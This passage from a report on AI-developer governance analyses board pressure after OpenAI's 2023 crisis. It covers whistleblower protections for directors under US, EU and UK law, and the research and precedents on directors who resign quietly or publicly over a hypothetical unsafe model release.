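Toner thought money was one reason people signed the letter, along with loyalty to colleagues, fear of losing their jobs, and fear that Altman would retaliate against critics if he won. In a November 2026 interview, Altman instead credited the support to having gathered people who cared about the same mission, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026). Most of the signatories probably had more than one of these motives, and their signatures don't show which mattered most.

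Even if as many as a third of the 700 signed only to protect the share sale, roughly 470 people, about 60% of the company, would still have threatened to leave for other reasons. The directors could have promised that the sale would go ahead, if investors were still willing to buy, but that alone would probably not have saved them.

### Dependence on Microsoft

Employees who threaten to resign usually risk their own income. Microsoft removed most of that risk by offering jobs to all of OpenAI's staff, and the board reinstated Altman soon afterwards, Piedmont Exedra reported. In a message to employees published in Altman and Taylor's *Sam Altman returns as CEO OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman thanked Microsoft's leaders for being "ready to welcome all of us" if he could not return.

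Microsoft had no vote on the nonprofit's board and no observer there until the settlement. It had invested in OpenAI since 2019, including $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI also trained its models on Microsoft's computers. The nonprofit's structure kept Microsoft from outvoting the directors but could not stop it from hiring OpenAI's staff.

If several investors had funded OpenAI, and none could have hired its staff, the directors could have waited longer. Employees would have had to find jobs one by one or trust Altman to start a new company. He could probably have raised the money quickly, and competitors would have hired the best researchers, so the board might have lost anyway. But this seems the most likely of the five changes to have altered the result, because employees would have found it much harder to carry out their threat to leave.

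Spreading a company's shares among many investors doesn't remove the pressure altogether. An investment firm can't offer jobs to the company's entire workforce, but it can still press the board. Two investment firms soon urged the board of the chipmaker Nvidia to reconsider after Jensen Huang left as chief executive in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Industry ‘will be fine’ after Jensen Huang’s ouster from Nvidia*.

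### Whether it could happen to the OpenAI Foundation

The Foundation's directors would face at least as much pressure if they tried to have Altman dismissed again. OpenAI was worth $852 billion by May 2026, according to Ortutay and O'Brien, so its employees have far more money at stake than in 2023. The Foundation does too, since a walkout could ruin the value of the equity that funds its grants. OpenAI depends less on Microsoft, which is now one of several large investors, but other companies could also hire a departing team.

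Most safety decisions would be much easier on staff than Altman's dismissal was. If the SSC delayed the model that failed its bioweapons test, employees would have to wait a few weeks rather than choose between their board and their chief executive. The committee could also show them a test result, which is better evidence than a colleague's screenshots. That may be one reason Kolter met no pushback over the delays his committee requested. The pressure would grow quickly if the committee stopped several models in a row, or if Altman threatened to leave over one of them.

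The mission-only rule would help the directors answer investors on safety matters, but it would do nothing to keep researchers from resigning.

### Whether it could happen to Anthropic's trust

About two weeks after the crisis, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap that the company's trust "could not remove the CEO or President (or any other employee of Anthropic)", even after appointing three directors to what was then a five-member board. This is accurate about the trustees but omits that the directors they elect could dismiss the chief executive if they had a majority.

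Working through the board would be slower than the vote at OpenAI. If trustees replaced directors first, the chief executive would have time to organise support, which Toner and her colleagues were trying to prevent. The seven founders might also leave together, perhaps taking many employees with them.

Amazon and Google could put pressure on Anthropic's board even though they cannot vote on its directors. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's directors in 2023 either, but it offered to hire OpenAI's staff. Either Amazon or Google could make Anthropic's staff a similar offer, since both employ many AI researchers and already supply Anthropic with computing power.

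Once employees can sell their shares on a stock exchange, their money no longer depends on one pending sale that a crisis might cancel. But they would also see the cost of a dismissal in the share price the same day.

The trust seems to have enough money to prepare better than the 2023 board did, by paying for lawyers, advisers and a search for a successor before anyone votes. The trustees might also keep much of the staff if they dismissed a chief executive for hiding the failed bioweapons test, because the employees who ran the test would already know the accusation was true. Trustees who could say only that they had lost confidence in the chief executive would probably be in as weak a position as OpenAI's directors were.

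## Whether whistleblower law protects directors

Directors who can't outvote or dismiss a chief executive can still take their evidence to a regulator. Many laws protect employees who do this, but few protect outside directors, because legislators were mostly thinking of people a boss could fire.

Suppose a developer releases a model despite a failed bioweapons test. A member of its safety committee, who argued against the launch, tells California's attorney general that the launch was unsafe. A year later the member's term ends, and the board picks someone else without giving a reason. To win a retaliation claim, the member would need a law that covers directors, protects reports of danger, and treats losing a board seat as retaliation.

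### California's SB 53

SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires large AI developers to follow their published safety frameworks. It also forbids developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law's transparency rules, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. According to the text on FindLaw, a covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

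A director on a safety committee does safety work but isn't an employee. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, concluded that neither SB 53 nor the rest of California's Labor Code protects board members, though some other whistleblower laws do. SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have come closer to covering them by counting corporate officers and some unpaid advisers as employees.

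The report itself would probably qualify. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed type, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. A covered employee who reported the failed test would only need reasonable cause to believe the danger was "specific and substantial".

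A court could also order the developer to stop retaliating against that employee while the case continued, and award legal fees if the employee won. Once the employee showed that the report had contributed to the punishment, the developer would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. This burden of proof would help a director a great deal, because a board that declines to reappoint someone rarely records why. The state's own fines are much weaker. LawAI put the maximum at $10,000 per violation, for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

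### Warnings that reach directors under SB 53

Under SB 53, directors mainly receive other people's warnings. A large developer must let covered employees report catastrophic dangers anonymously through an internal channel, and must give each person who reports a monthly update on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. For a committee with no staff, these reports may be the only regular information that managers don't select.

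If a researcher reported the failed test a week before launch, just after a quarterly update, the directors might not see the report for almost three months. The law sets only a minimum, so a safety committee could ask the company to forward urgent reports the same day.

Under SB 53, a company doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing, but the text on FindLaw doesn't forbid sharing it. An accused chief executive could therefore read the report unless the company's own rules prevented that. LawAI warned that companies could often work out who had sent an anonymous report, and that SB 53 does not explicitly stop them from trying.

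At OpenAI, the developer is presumably the PBC or one of its subsidiaries, so the rule entitles only that company's directors to the reports. Kolter is not one of them, though he should still get the reports under paragraph 10 of the California memorandum. Christiano would have to rely on the terms of his observer's seat to get them. OpenAI could avoid any doubt by sending every report to the whole SSC.

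It is also unclear whether the law protects an employee who skips the channel and writes to Kolter directly. SB 53 protects reports to "a person with authority over the covered employee", or to another covered employee who can investigate the problem. A director of the PBC might well count as having authority over its staff. Someone who sits only on the Foundation's board has a weaker claim, although the SSC can stop the employee's project. An employee would be safer using the channel, or sending the same report to the attorney general.

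A director who gets these written reports every quarter can't easily claim ignorance in a suit over the oversight duty. SB 53 therefore makes directors more answerable for what they know, but does not protect them if they report it to the state.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

The whistleblower section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 applies to companies that have registered their shares for public trading or must file reports with the federal securities regulator. Anthropic came under it through its 2026 stock-market listing, while OpenAI has no listed shares. The section, in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, bars covered companies from punishing "an employee" for reporting shareholder fraud or a breach of securities rules to a federal agency, Congress or a superior.

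The case closest to the committee member's is *Moody v. American National Insurance Company* (2020), from a federal district court in Texas. Robert Moody Jr. owned an agency that sold the company's insurance and was a non-voting advisory member of the company's board. He complained to the board and officers about what he believed were breaches of securities rules, and sued on the company's behalf. He alleged that the company then removed him from the advisory board, cancelled its contracts with his agency and moved to end the agency's office lease.

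The court dismissed Moody's claim without deciding whether the company had retaliated. It held that being a director does not by itself make someone an employee, and it refused to extend the act to "board members, whether elected or advisory". A director who also has a separate job at the company can still qualify as an employee through that job. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit agreed in 2021 that Moody was not an employee, but its opinion was unpublished and generally does not bind later courts.

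A director could point to the Labor Department's broader definition, which includes anyone whose employment the company "could affect". The department's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Digest* describes a 2007 decision in which an administrative judge used that definition to protect an independent contractor. But the judge in *Moody* considered the same definition and was not persuaded. Since 2024, courts have also had less reason to defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

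The act covers reports of fraud and securities violations, so even a director who counted as an employee would not be protected for reporting only that a release was unsafe. The director would have to believe that the developer had misled investors, for instance by telling them that it never releases a model that fails a bioweapons test. The director would have 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. An employee who wins can get the job back, along with lost pay and legal costs.

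Another part of Sarbanes-Oxley makes it a crime to harm "any person", which includes directors, in retaliation for giving a federal law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence. Harm includes interfering with the person's livelihood. But only prosecutors can enforce this provision, it would not cover a report to California's attorney general, and releasing a dangerous model may not be a federal offence.

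A court would probably reject a director's claim under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 for the same reason as in *Moody*. The act defines a whistleblower as "any individual" who reports a securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but it forbids only retaliation by an "employer" in the terms of someone's employment. The committee member also went to a regulator other than the SEC. According to National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Dodd-Frank Act Whistleblower Protections*, the Supreme Court held in 2018 that the act protects only people who report to the SEC.

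Dodd-Frank also rewards whistleblowers with 10% to 30% of the money collected when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Directors usually can't claim a reward for what they learn on the board. The rule, which the SEC (2026) restated in a March order, excludes information that a director, officer or trustee got because someone told them about alleged misconduct, or through the company's own processes for finding and fixing violations. A briefing to a safety committee could easily count as such a process. The exclusion makes some sense, since a director's first job is to fix the problem, and a large reward might tempt some to let it grow.

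One exception lets a director qualify for an award 120 days after giving the information to the audit committee or the chief legal officer. Davis Polk's *Former Company Officer Permitted to Claim Whistleblower Award* describes an officer who received nearly half a million dollars after reporting internally and waiting that long. The wait affects only the award, so a director can report a securities violation to the SEC on the day they learn of it.

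Directors can also be defendants in whistleblower cases. In 2015 a federal court in California let the former general counsel of Bio-Rad, a laboratory supplier, sue its board members personally for retaliation, according to the law firm Proskauer. Under rulings like this and *Moody*, directors who vote to punish an employee for reporting fraud could owe that employee damages, but a fellow director they drop from the board for making the same report could not claim any.

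### New York's laws and the federal bill

New York's RAISE Act sets safety and reporting rules for large AI developers from January 2027. It has no whistleblower section, because its sponsors removed it before the legislature passed the bill. The committee member would have to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which applies to every industry.

Section 740 is wider than California's law in two ways. It protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" even if nobody broke the law, and it covers independent contractors who work in the employer's business as well as employees. A paid outside director might argue that they are such a contractor, but directors supervise the business and don't normally work for it, so a court could accept or reject the argument. A director who did their board work outside New York might not be able to use the law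 at all.

Six U.S. senators, three from each party, proposed a national law, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would protect employees and independent contractors who report AI-related violations, security weaknesses or a failure to deal with a serious danger to the public. To be covered, directors would again have to argue that they are a kind of contractor. A whistleblower who won their case could get their job back and twice their lost pay.

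Senator Chuck Grassley's office announced that 22 groups had written to support the bill, but it was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. If it has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. That would be a good opportunity to explicitly include directors among the people it protects.

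### The European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) includes directors among the whistleblowers it protects. Article 4 covers members of a company's administrative, management or supervisory body, "including non-executive members", as well as shareholders, contractors and volunteers.

The rest of the directive favors the committee member. It bans any retaliation, including by omission, so a decision not to reappoint someone should count. Once the member shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the court must presume that the harm was retaliation unless whoever caused it proves otherwise. The member can claim full compensation, and no contract can waive these rights.

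The directive also protects companies that the whistleblower owns or works for, and it bans cancelling a contract for goods or services as a reprisal. This would matter to a director like Adam D'Angelo, whose company Quora depends on OpenAI's models. OpenAI could hurt him far more by changing Quora's terms than by ending his director's fee. Moody, who lost his agency's contracts along with his seat, would have benefited from the same rule.

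The directive protects reports about breaches of listed EU laws, which now include the AI Act. Protection against retaliation applies to reports about AI Act breaches from 2 August 2026, according to Eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most advanced models, began enforcing the act that day. Developers of those models must address risks of large-scale harm, including biological risks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A developer that ignored a failed bioweapons test could well be in breach of the act.

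The main obstacle is geographic, since AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, advises that the protection applies to people whose contracts come under EU law. An outside director of a French developer such as Mistral should qualify, but Kolter and Narasimhan, who serve American bodies under American law, probably would not. Some member states may also be late in putting the extension into practice, according to Artificialintelligenceact.eu, a guide to the AI Act.

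American directors can still send information to the AI Office, whose confidential reporting tool is open to people who work with developers. They would have no assurance of keeping their seats, and the process is slow. The office confirms receipt within seven working days and usually reports back within three months, so a director who used the tool a week before a launch might not have an acknowledgement before the launch.

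The directive also protects a person who goes public if they reasonably believe the breach may pose an imminent danger, such as irreversible damage. LawAI noted that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, however urgent the danger.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects "workers" who report crimes, breaches of legal duties or dangers to anyone's health or safety. The last category should cover an unsafe model even if its release was legal. Workers include people who personally do work under a contract, unless the other party is their client or customer. Some outside directors' letters of appointment might meet this definition, but other directors hold an office without such a contract.

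British courts have been moving towards protecting office-holders. In *Gilham v Ministry of Justice* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that a judge who had complained about court cuts was not a worker in the ordinary sense, but it extended whistleblower protection to her because excluding judges would violate their human rights. In 2024 the Employment Appeal Tribunal applied the same reasoning to Nigel MacLennan, an unpaid trustee of the British Psychological Society, and told a lower tribunal to reconsider whether the law covered him. A safety director of a British developer could make a similar argument but might wait years for a court to decide it.

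### How the committee member would fare

| Law | Is the member covered? | Protected reports | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act | Court orders, legal fees |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | No, according to *Moody* | Shareholder fraud, or a breach of securities rules | Job back, lost pay |
| Dodd-Frank | Probably not | Securities violations reported to the SEC | Job back, double lost pay |
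| New York's RAISE Act | No | None | None |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Unclear | Illegal acts, or danger to the public | Job back, lost pay |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Unclear | AI violations, security weaknesses or serious danger | Job back, double lost pay |
| EU directive | Yes, if EU law applies to the seat | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed laws | Full compensation |
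| UK Employment Rights Act | Unclear | Crimes, breaches of legal duty or danger to health | Compensation without a cap |

Even if American whistleblower laws applied to directors, their remedies would be of little use. Most outside directors would recover only modest lost pay, and a court seems very unlikely to order the OpenAI Foundation to give a removed director their seat back.

### Confidentiality and trade secrets

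A director who makes a report also risks being sued for it. A director's duty of loyalty includes keeping the board's business confidential, and many companies add a written confidentiality agreement. The company might claim damages from a director who passed test results to a regulator, and it would be unlikely to indemnify someone it was suing. A Delaware court would probably not punish a director for honestly reporting illegal conduct to the proper authority, but it is harder to predict how the court would treat a report that a lawful release was dangerous.

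Two federal rules help directors because they aren't limited to employees. One, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, protects any individual who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, as long as the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A director who thinks a release was dangerous but legal therefore can't rely on it. The protected disclosures could include a model's test results, and the officials include state ones such as California's attorney general. The Act protects against claims under trade-secret law but does not mention claims for breach of contract or breach of a director's duties.

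SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede an individual from contacting the commission about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC has applied the rule to both private and listed companies, so it should bind OpenAI. If a director contacts the SEC first, the rule expressly allows SEC staff to talk to them without asking the company's lawyers. The rule does not help a director who wants to talk to another regulator.

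SSC members can probably report concerns most safely to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Those officials legally supervise the charity, so it would be strange to call a member disloyal for telling them that it was failing in its purpose. Disclosing information that Kolter and Christiano receive as observers at the PBC is riskier, because the PBC could argue that it shared the information in confidence for a narrower purpose.

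A director should leave the company's legal advice out of any whistleblowing report, because the privilege that keeps it secret belongs to the company and one director can't waive it. Even the EU whistleblower directive leaves legal privilege intact.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The best-known dispute over secrecy at an AI developer concerned employees. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that banned them for life from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

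Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He also said he had not known about the threat to do so, although Vox published company documents that gave OpenAI this power and bore his signature. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released most of them from the ban on criticising the company. That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected the right of staff to contact them, and it later published its policy on raising concerns. The SEC does not seem to have imposed a penalty.

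The dispute had more effect on legislation. Grassley's office cited AI companies' alleged use of restrictive exit and secrecy agreements as a reason for the federal bill, and SB 53 now bars developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from reporting catastrophic dangers. A developer could still ask a departing director to sign such a contract, subject to the two federal rules. A director with unvested shares, like the outside directors at Anthropic, might agree in order to keep them, while one paid only in cash would have little reason to sign.

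### Whether directors need this protection

The usual reason for excluding directors from whistleblower protection is that they already have power. An employee who finds a danger has to persuade someone else to act, while a director can question the chief executive, inspect the records and vote. Members of the SSC can halt a release themselves. Outside directors also tend to have other jobs, so losing a seat rarely threatens their livelihood.

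There is also a good reason not to protect the seat itself. The people who elect a board need to be able to replace a careless or mistaken director, and they don't normally have to explain why. If a report to a regulator made a director hard to remove, a weak director could file one just before the vote. At Anthropic, a court that forced the trustees to keep a director would weaken the one body meant to choose directors without regard to profit.

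But directors usually need a majority to use their power. Kolter and Christiano have two of the SSC's five votes and none on the PBC's board. If the other three members approved the release, they would know about the danger and be unable to stop it, which is roughly an employee's position. An observer with no committee seat has even less power. The argument from power is strong for a board acting together but weak for a dissenting member, who is the most likely to go to a regulator.

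The law could protect directors who report a serious danger in good faith, in confidence and to the right authority. They would be immune from claims for breach of confidence, and could claim compensation if the company retaliated against them or their own businesses. The electors would not have to reappoint them. Developers could put most of these protections in a director's letter of appointment without waiting for legislation.

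New York already requires larger nonprofits incorporated there to adopt a policy under which no "director, officer, employee or volunteer" suffers retaliation for reporting in good faith that the organisation broke the law or its own policies. A New York appeals court has held that individuals can't sue under the statute, which weakens the protection. The statute doesn't bind the OpenAI Foundation, a Delaware corporation, but the Foundation's board could adopt the same policy by an ordinary vote.

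## Leaving quietly or publicly

A safety director who has lost the argument over the failed bioweapons test can stay on the board and keep arguing, resign without mentioning the disagreement (a quiet resignation), or resign and state the disagreement (a public one). A director who loses a vote on a launch and then leaves "to focus on other commitments" has resigned quietly, even if the company announces the departure in a press release.

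### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman described this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or complain in the hope of changing it (voice). Loyalty makes them complain for longer before they leave. A complaint carries more weight from someone who could leave. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation loses its best critics.

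Hirschman saw that people can't escape an organisation's failures by leaving if those failures affect everyone. A customer can avoid a bad product by no longer buying it, but an official who resigns over a war still has to live with the war. Such people have a good reason to stay, since they may be able to prevent something worse. He warned that this can also become an excuse for staying far too long, because even a little influence over a policy seems more valuable as the policy gets worse.

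Safety directors are in much the same position as the official. Resigning would not protect them or anyone else from a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, and their side would lose a vote. Suppose three of the SSC's five members want to release the model, and Kolter and Christiano don't. If Christiano resigned, the vote would go from three against two to three against one.

Threatening to resign publicly may achieve more than resigning, because the director keeps the vote while the managers consider the threat. Managers would take a threat from Kolter unusually seriously, because the restructuring agreements would make him awkward to replace. But a director can do this only once or twice before colleagues stop believing it, and some of them might welcome the chance to appoint someone more agreeable.

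### What Anthropic would have to disclose

Companies listed in the United States must report important events to investors on Form 8-K, generally within four business days. Item 5.02 covers the departure of directors and has applied to Anthropic since it listed in November 2026.

The SEC's *Form 8-K* requires a company to explain a director's departure if the director resigned, or refused to stand for re-election, because of a disagreement over the company's "operations, policies or practices" that an executive officer knew about. The company must briefly describe the disagreement, list the director's committees and file any letter the director wrote about leaving. It must also give the director a copy of its account and, if the director disputes that account in a letter, file the letter within two business days. For most other departures, the company reports only the departure and its date.

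The rule covers disagreements about how a board handles a problem as well as about the problem itself. Hewlett-Packard reported in 2006 that a director, Thomas Perkins, had resigned, but not why. He had objected to how the chair and other directors dealt with a colleague suspected of leaking to the press. Staff guidance from the SEC (2017) cites the case as an example of a disagreement that a company must disclose. The SEC ordered Hewlett-Packard not to break the rule again but did not fine it. The rule should also cover a director who resigned because a safety committee ignored a warning, even if the director had no firm view on whether the model was safe.

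The table applies the rule to Vas Narasimhan, a member of Anthropic's safety and risk committee, after a dispute over the failed test.

| Event | What Anthropic would have to report under item 5.02 |
|---|---|
| He resigns over the test, and an executive knows it | The disagreement, his committees and any letter |
| He refuses to stand again because of the test, and an executive knows it | The same |
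| He resigns and tells no executive why | The fact and the date |
| The trust removes him without cause | The fact and the date |
| The trust chooses someone else when his term ends | Probably nothing about the dispute |
| The board takes him off the safety and risk committee | Probably nothing |
| A trustee resigns over the same test | Nothing |

The rule helps a director who wants to speak much more than it helps investors learn about one who doesn't. Narasimhan could ensure full disclosure by writing to the chief executive that he was resigning over the decision to release the model. Anthropic would have to file the letter, so he would need to write it for public readers. He could state that the model had failed a bioweapons test and that he had voted against its release, without describing the prompts that made it fail. Even a short letter might raise confidentiality problems, and he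 would do well to have his own lawyer read it first.

The rule covers a company's directors and certain senior officers, so it doesn't apply to trustees. Anthropic could report a trustee's resignation voluntarily. It would be strange if investors learned why one director had left but not why a trustee had, even though the trustees can replace most of the board.

OpenAI has no listed shares, so the rule doesn't apply to it. If the PBC listed its shares, the rule would cover the PBC's directors, including the three SSC members who sit on its board. It still wouldn't cover Kolter or Christiano, the two members most independent of the PBC, because they are directors only of the Foundation. Either could leave without the PBC having to explain it.

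### Rulings on directors who resigned

Delaware law lets a director resign at any time, and the company can't refuse. But in two 2013 rulings, judges warned that resigning might not end a director's responsibility, and might itself breach the director's duties.

In the first, *In re Puda Coal*, shareholders alleged that the chair and chief executive of a company with mines in China had transferred its assets to himself. The independent directors, a majority of the board, did not notice for 18 months. They tried to investigate, met obstruction and resigned. *Can You Resign from the Board of a Troubled Company?* (Katz and McIntosh, 2013) reported that Leo Strine, the judge in the *Oracle* case, strongly criticised them for leaving the company in the hands of a man they believed had robbed it, when they could have made it join the shareholders' lawsuit against him. Strine told them that in some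 circumstances "running away does not immunize you".

The other case concerned Fuqi, a jewellery company that had sent about $130 million to little-known businesses in China. Two members of its audit committee, Eileen Brody and Victor Hollander, resigned in protest because management had not paid the lawyers and accountants who were investigating. Fuqi filed their letters with an 8-K and blamed the unpaid bills on a dispute with its insurer, which they contested in writing. Glasscock (2013), in *Rich v. Chong*, accepted that the two might have acted in good faith, but refused to treat them as "automatically exonerated" by resigning.

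The judges in both cases decided only that the shareholders' claims could go ahead, not that any director was liable. At that stage they had to assume the allegations were true. Both cases also involved missing money, and the independent directors in *Puda Coal* had the votes to act. A safety director who argued against a launch, lost the vote and then resigned would be in a much better position.

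The corporate lawyers Katz and McIntosh thought that a director who simply disagrees with a company's strategy can usually leave on good terms, but that one who discovers wrongdoing should first try to stop it, get independent legal advice and have the concerns recorded in the minutes. They warned that such a director may have a duty to stay for the full term if that would limit the harm.

A decision to release the failed model could fall on either side of this line. If the managers had a plausible fix and followed the company's safety framework, the dispute would look like a disagreement over strategy. If they hid the test result, or broke the framework and therefore California law, a director who left without telling anyone would be closer to the directors in *Puda Coal*. A member of the SSC could reduce the risk by writing before leaving to the attorneys general of California and Delaware,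 who could act on the warning after the member had gone.

Eckstein and Granov, in *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, argue that the two rulings discourage directors from resigning in protest. The rulings may well deter nervous directors, but the judges mainly criticised the directors for abandoning their companies, which is a stronger reason not to leave early than not to leave publicly. A court has less to criticise in a director who seriously tries to stop the release and then explains the resignation than in one who leaves quietly.

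### How often directors explain themselves

Directors of large companies almost never resign in public over a disagreement. Eckstein and Granov reviewed more than 54,000 8-K filings by S&P 500 companies from 2016 to 2024 and counted 3,825 resignations by directors. The companies attributed four of them, or about one in a thousand, to a disagreement. These disclosures often came after the dispute was already public, so investors learned little from them.

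Most of the other departures probably did not involve a disagreement, since directors also retire, move and take other jobs. But some followed disagreements that were not disclosed. Peter Thiel, an early investor in Meta, did not stand for re-election to its board in 2022, and the company reported no disagreement. Eckstein and Granov cite later news reports that he had clashed with Mark Zuckerberg over the company's spending on virtual worlds.

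They give four reasons why a director might keep quiet: fear of being sued, fear of being seen as a troublemaker, friendship with the rest of the board, and money. All four may apply to a safety director. For example, if Narasimhan announced that he had resigned over a failed bioweapons test, his Anthropic shares would probably lose value.

Disclosure rules seem to bring out some disputes. The SEC began requiring companies to disclose disagreements in 2004. *Upheaval in the Boardroom* (Dewally and Peck, 2010), a study of 168 resignations from 1995 to 2006, found that the number of resignations over disputes with management more than doubled after 2004. Public disputes may be more common at small companies than in the S&P 500. A later version of the study found 181 resignations amid disputes at 80 small firms.

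Dewally and Peck searched the press from 1990 to 2003 for outside directors who had announced their resignations, and compared 52 of them with 52 who left without an announcement. About half of those who announced their resignations said they were too busy, and the other half criticised the company or its managers. Those who made announcements were mostly working professionals in their mid-fifties. The directors who left without one were typically retired and about ten years older, so they had less need to protect a reputation.

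The critics tended to come from companies with weak boards and falling profits, and many had served on the audit or pay committee, so they were the people outsiders would most likely blame for bad accounts. By the same logic, members of a safety committee have more reason than other directors to distance themselves from a dangerous release, and Kolter, who chairs the SSC, has the most reason to do so.

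### What happens to the company and the director

Dewally and Peck also found that the criticised companies were more likely to change their management in the next six months, and that their shares beat the market. They concluded that public criticism puts pressure on boards. The result is encouraging, but it rests on about 26 resignations, and struggling companies often replace managers anyway. The changes also pleased shareholders, whereas a safety director's criticism might persuade a company to do something that shareholders dislike.

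A quiet departure can also be a warning. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015), in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, studied surprise departures, those not explained by factors such as age and other commitments. An earlier version of their research covered 64,105 outside directors at 10,513 companies from 1989 to 2004, according to Business Ethics' *The Dark Side of Independent Board Members* (2010). In the year after a surprise departure, companies were more likely to correct their accounts, face a securities-fraud suit or suffer a sudden fall in their share price. There was no such increase after expected departures.

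This pattern could arise because losing a good director causes trouble, or because directors leave when they see trouble coming. To separate the two explanations, Fahlenbrach and colleagues looked at directors who had died, since their deaths weren't a response to the company's prospects. Companies that lost directors this way had no more trouble than usual. That suggests the directors who left by choice had seen trouble coming, but few directors die in office, so the test can't rule out some harm from losing them.

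Directors often give unhelpful reasons for leaving. *Do Outside Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth* (Huang, Segal and colleagues) found that when the reasons were vague, uncheckable or missing, the company tended to have poor results both before and after the departure. Share prices fell when directors left this way, which suggests that investors noticed.

Directors who leave before trouble only partly protect their careers. *Leaving before bad times* (Dou, 2017) compared directors of companies that faced lawsuits, corrected their accounts or had similar trouble. Those who left shortly before the trouble lost more of their other board seats than those who stayed through it, but fewer than those who left afterwards. Dou concluded that other companies were penalising directors for leaving early. Staying looks best for a director's career, though this may be partly because stronger directors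 are more willing to stay.

All of this research concerns ordinary companies, and most of it is about financial trouble. A director can see bad accounts months before investors do, but no one can be sure that a model that failed a test will ever hurt anybody. A safety director who resigned over a release that turned out harmless might look foolish, even if the worry was reasonable. Dou's finding doesn't show what happens to directors who explain why they left, so Eckstein and Granov's claim that other boards shun them is plausible but uncertain.

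### Departures from AI boards and councils

The clearest public resignation over an AI product came from members of the outside AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a small police trial of a Taser-armed drone. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to put such drones in schools. Nine board members resigned together and explained why, and Axon paused the project at about the same time.

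Several things made this easier than resigning over a failed bioweapons test would be. Axon had already announced the plan, so the members did not have to reveal any secrets. They left as a group, which made it hard to dismiss the resignations as one person's grudge. As advisers, they also had no vote to give up.

Google's advisory council on AI, announced in March 2019, lasted little more than a week. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of its eight members, Kay Coles James, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew and said the council was not the right forum for his work. Google then closed the council. The dispute was over who should advise Google and had little to do with product safety.

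The known departures from the boards and councils of AI companies, leaving aside those of November 2023, fall into these groups:

| Stated reason | Who left |
|---|---|
| Objection to a product | Nine members of Axon's ethics board (2022) |
| Wrong forum for the work | Alessandro Acquisti, Google's council (2019) |
| Possible conflict of interest | Elon Musk (2018) and Reid Hoffman (2023), OpenAI; Jason Matheny, Anthropic's trust (2023) |
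| Another job or a political campaign | Will Hurd (2023) and Fidji Simo (2025), OpenAI; Paul Christiano (2024) and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (2026), Anthropic's trust |
| Withdrawal from public roles after a scandal | Lawrence Summers, OpenAI (2025) |
| None that OpenAI seems to have published | Shivon Zilis, OpenAI (2023) |

Most of these reasons are easy to believe. Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, whose research on AI policy could have conflicted with a role at Anthropic. Christiano left to lead AI safety work at a US government institute. Hoffman was investing in AI companies, Hurd was running for president, and Summers resigned after the release of his emails with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Zilis, who has children with Musk, left around the time Musk was founding a rival developer, xAI.

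Even an uncontroversial departure can change what a board can do. Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd left OpenAI's board between March and July 2023, which cut it from nine members to six and made it possible for four directors to dismiss Altman that November. The departures of Matheny and Christiano left Anthropic's trust with three of its five seats filled during a period when it was supposed to be taking control of the company's board. No replacement seems to have joined until June 2025.

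The table contains no documented case of a safety director at a large AI developer resigning over safety, and none seems to have come to light in 2026 either. The Axon members came closest, but they were advisers. Toner and McCauley had complaints about safety oversight, but they gave up their seats in a settlement.

Employees have been much more outspoken. *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was acting responsibly. Mint reported that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned that autumn and explained in The Atlantic that he thought the company wasn't being nearly careful enough.

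### What a quiet departure tells outsiders

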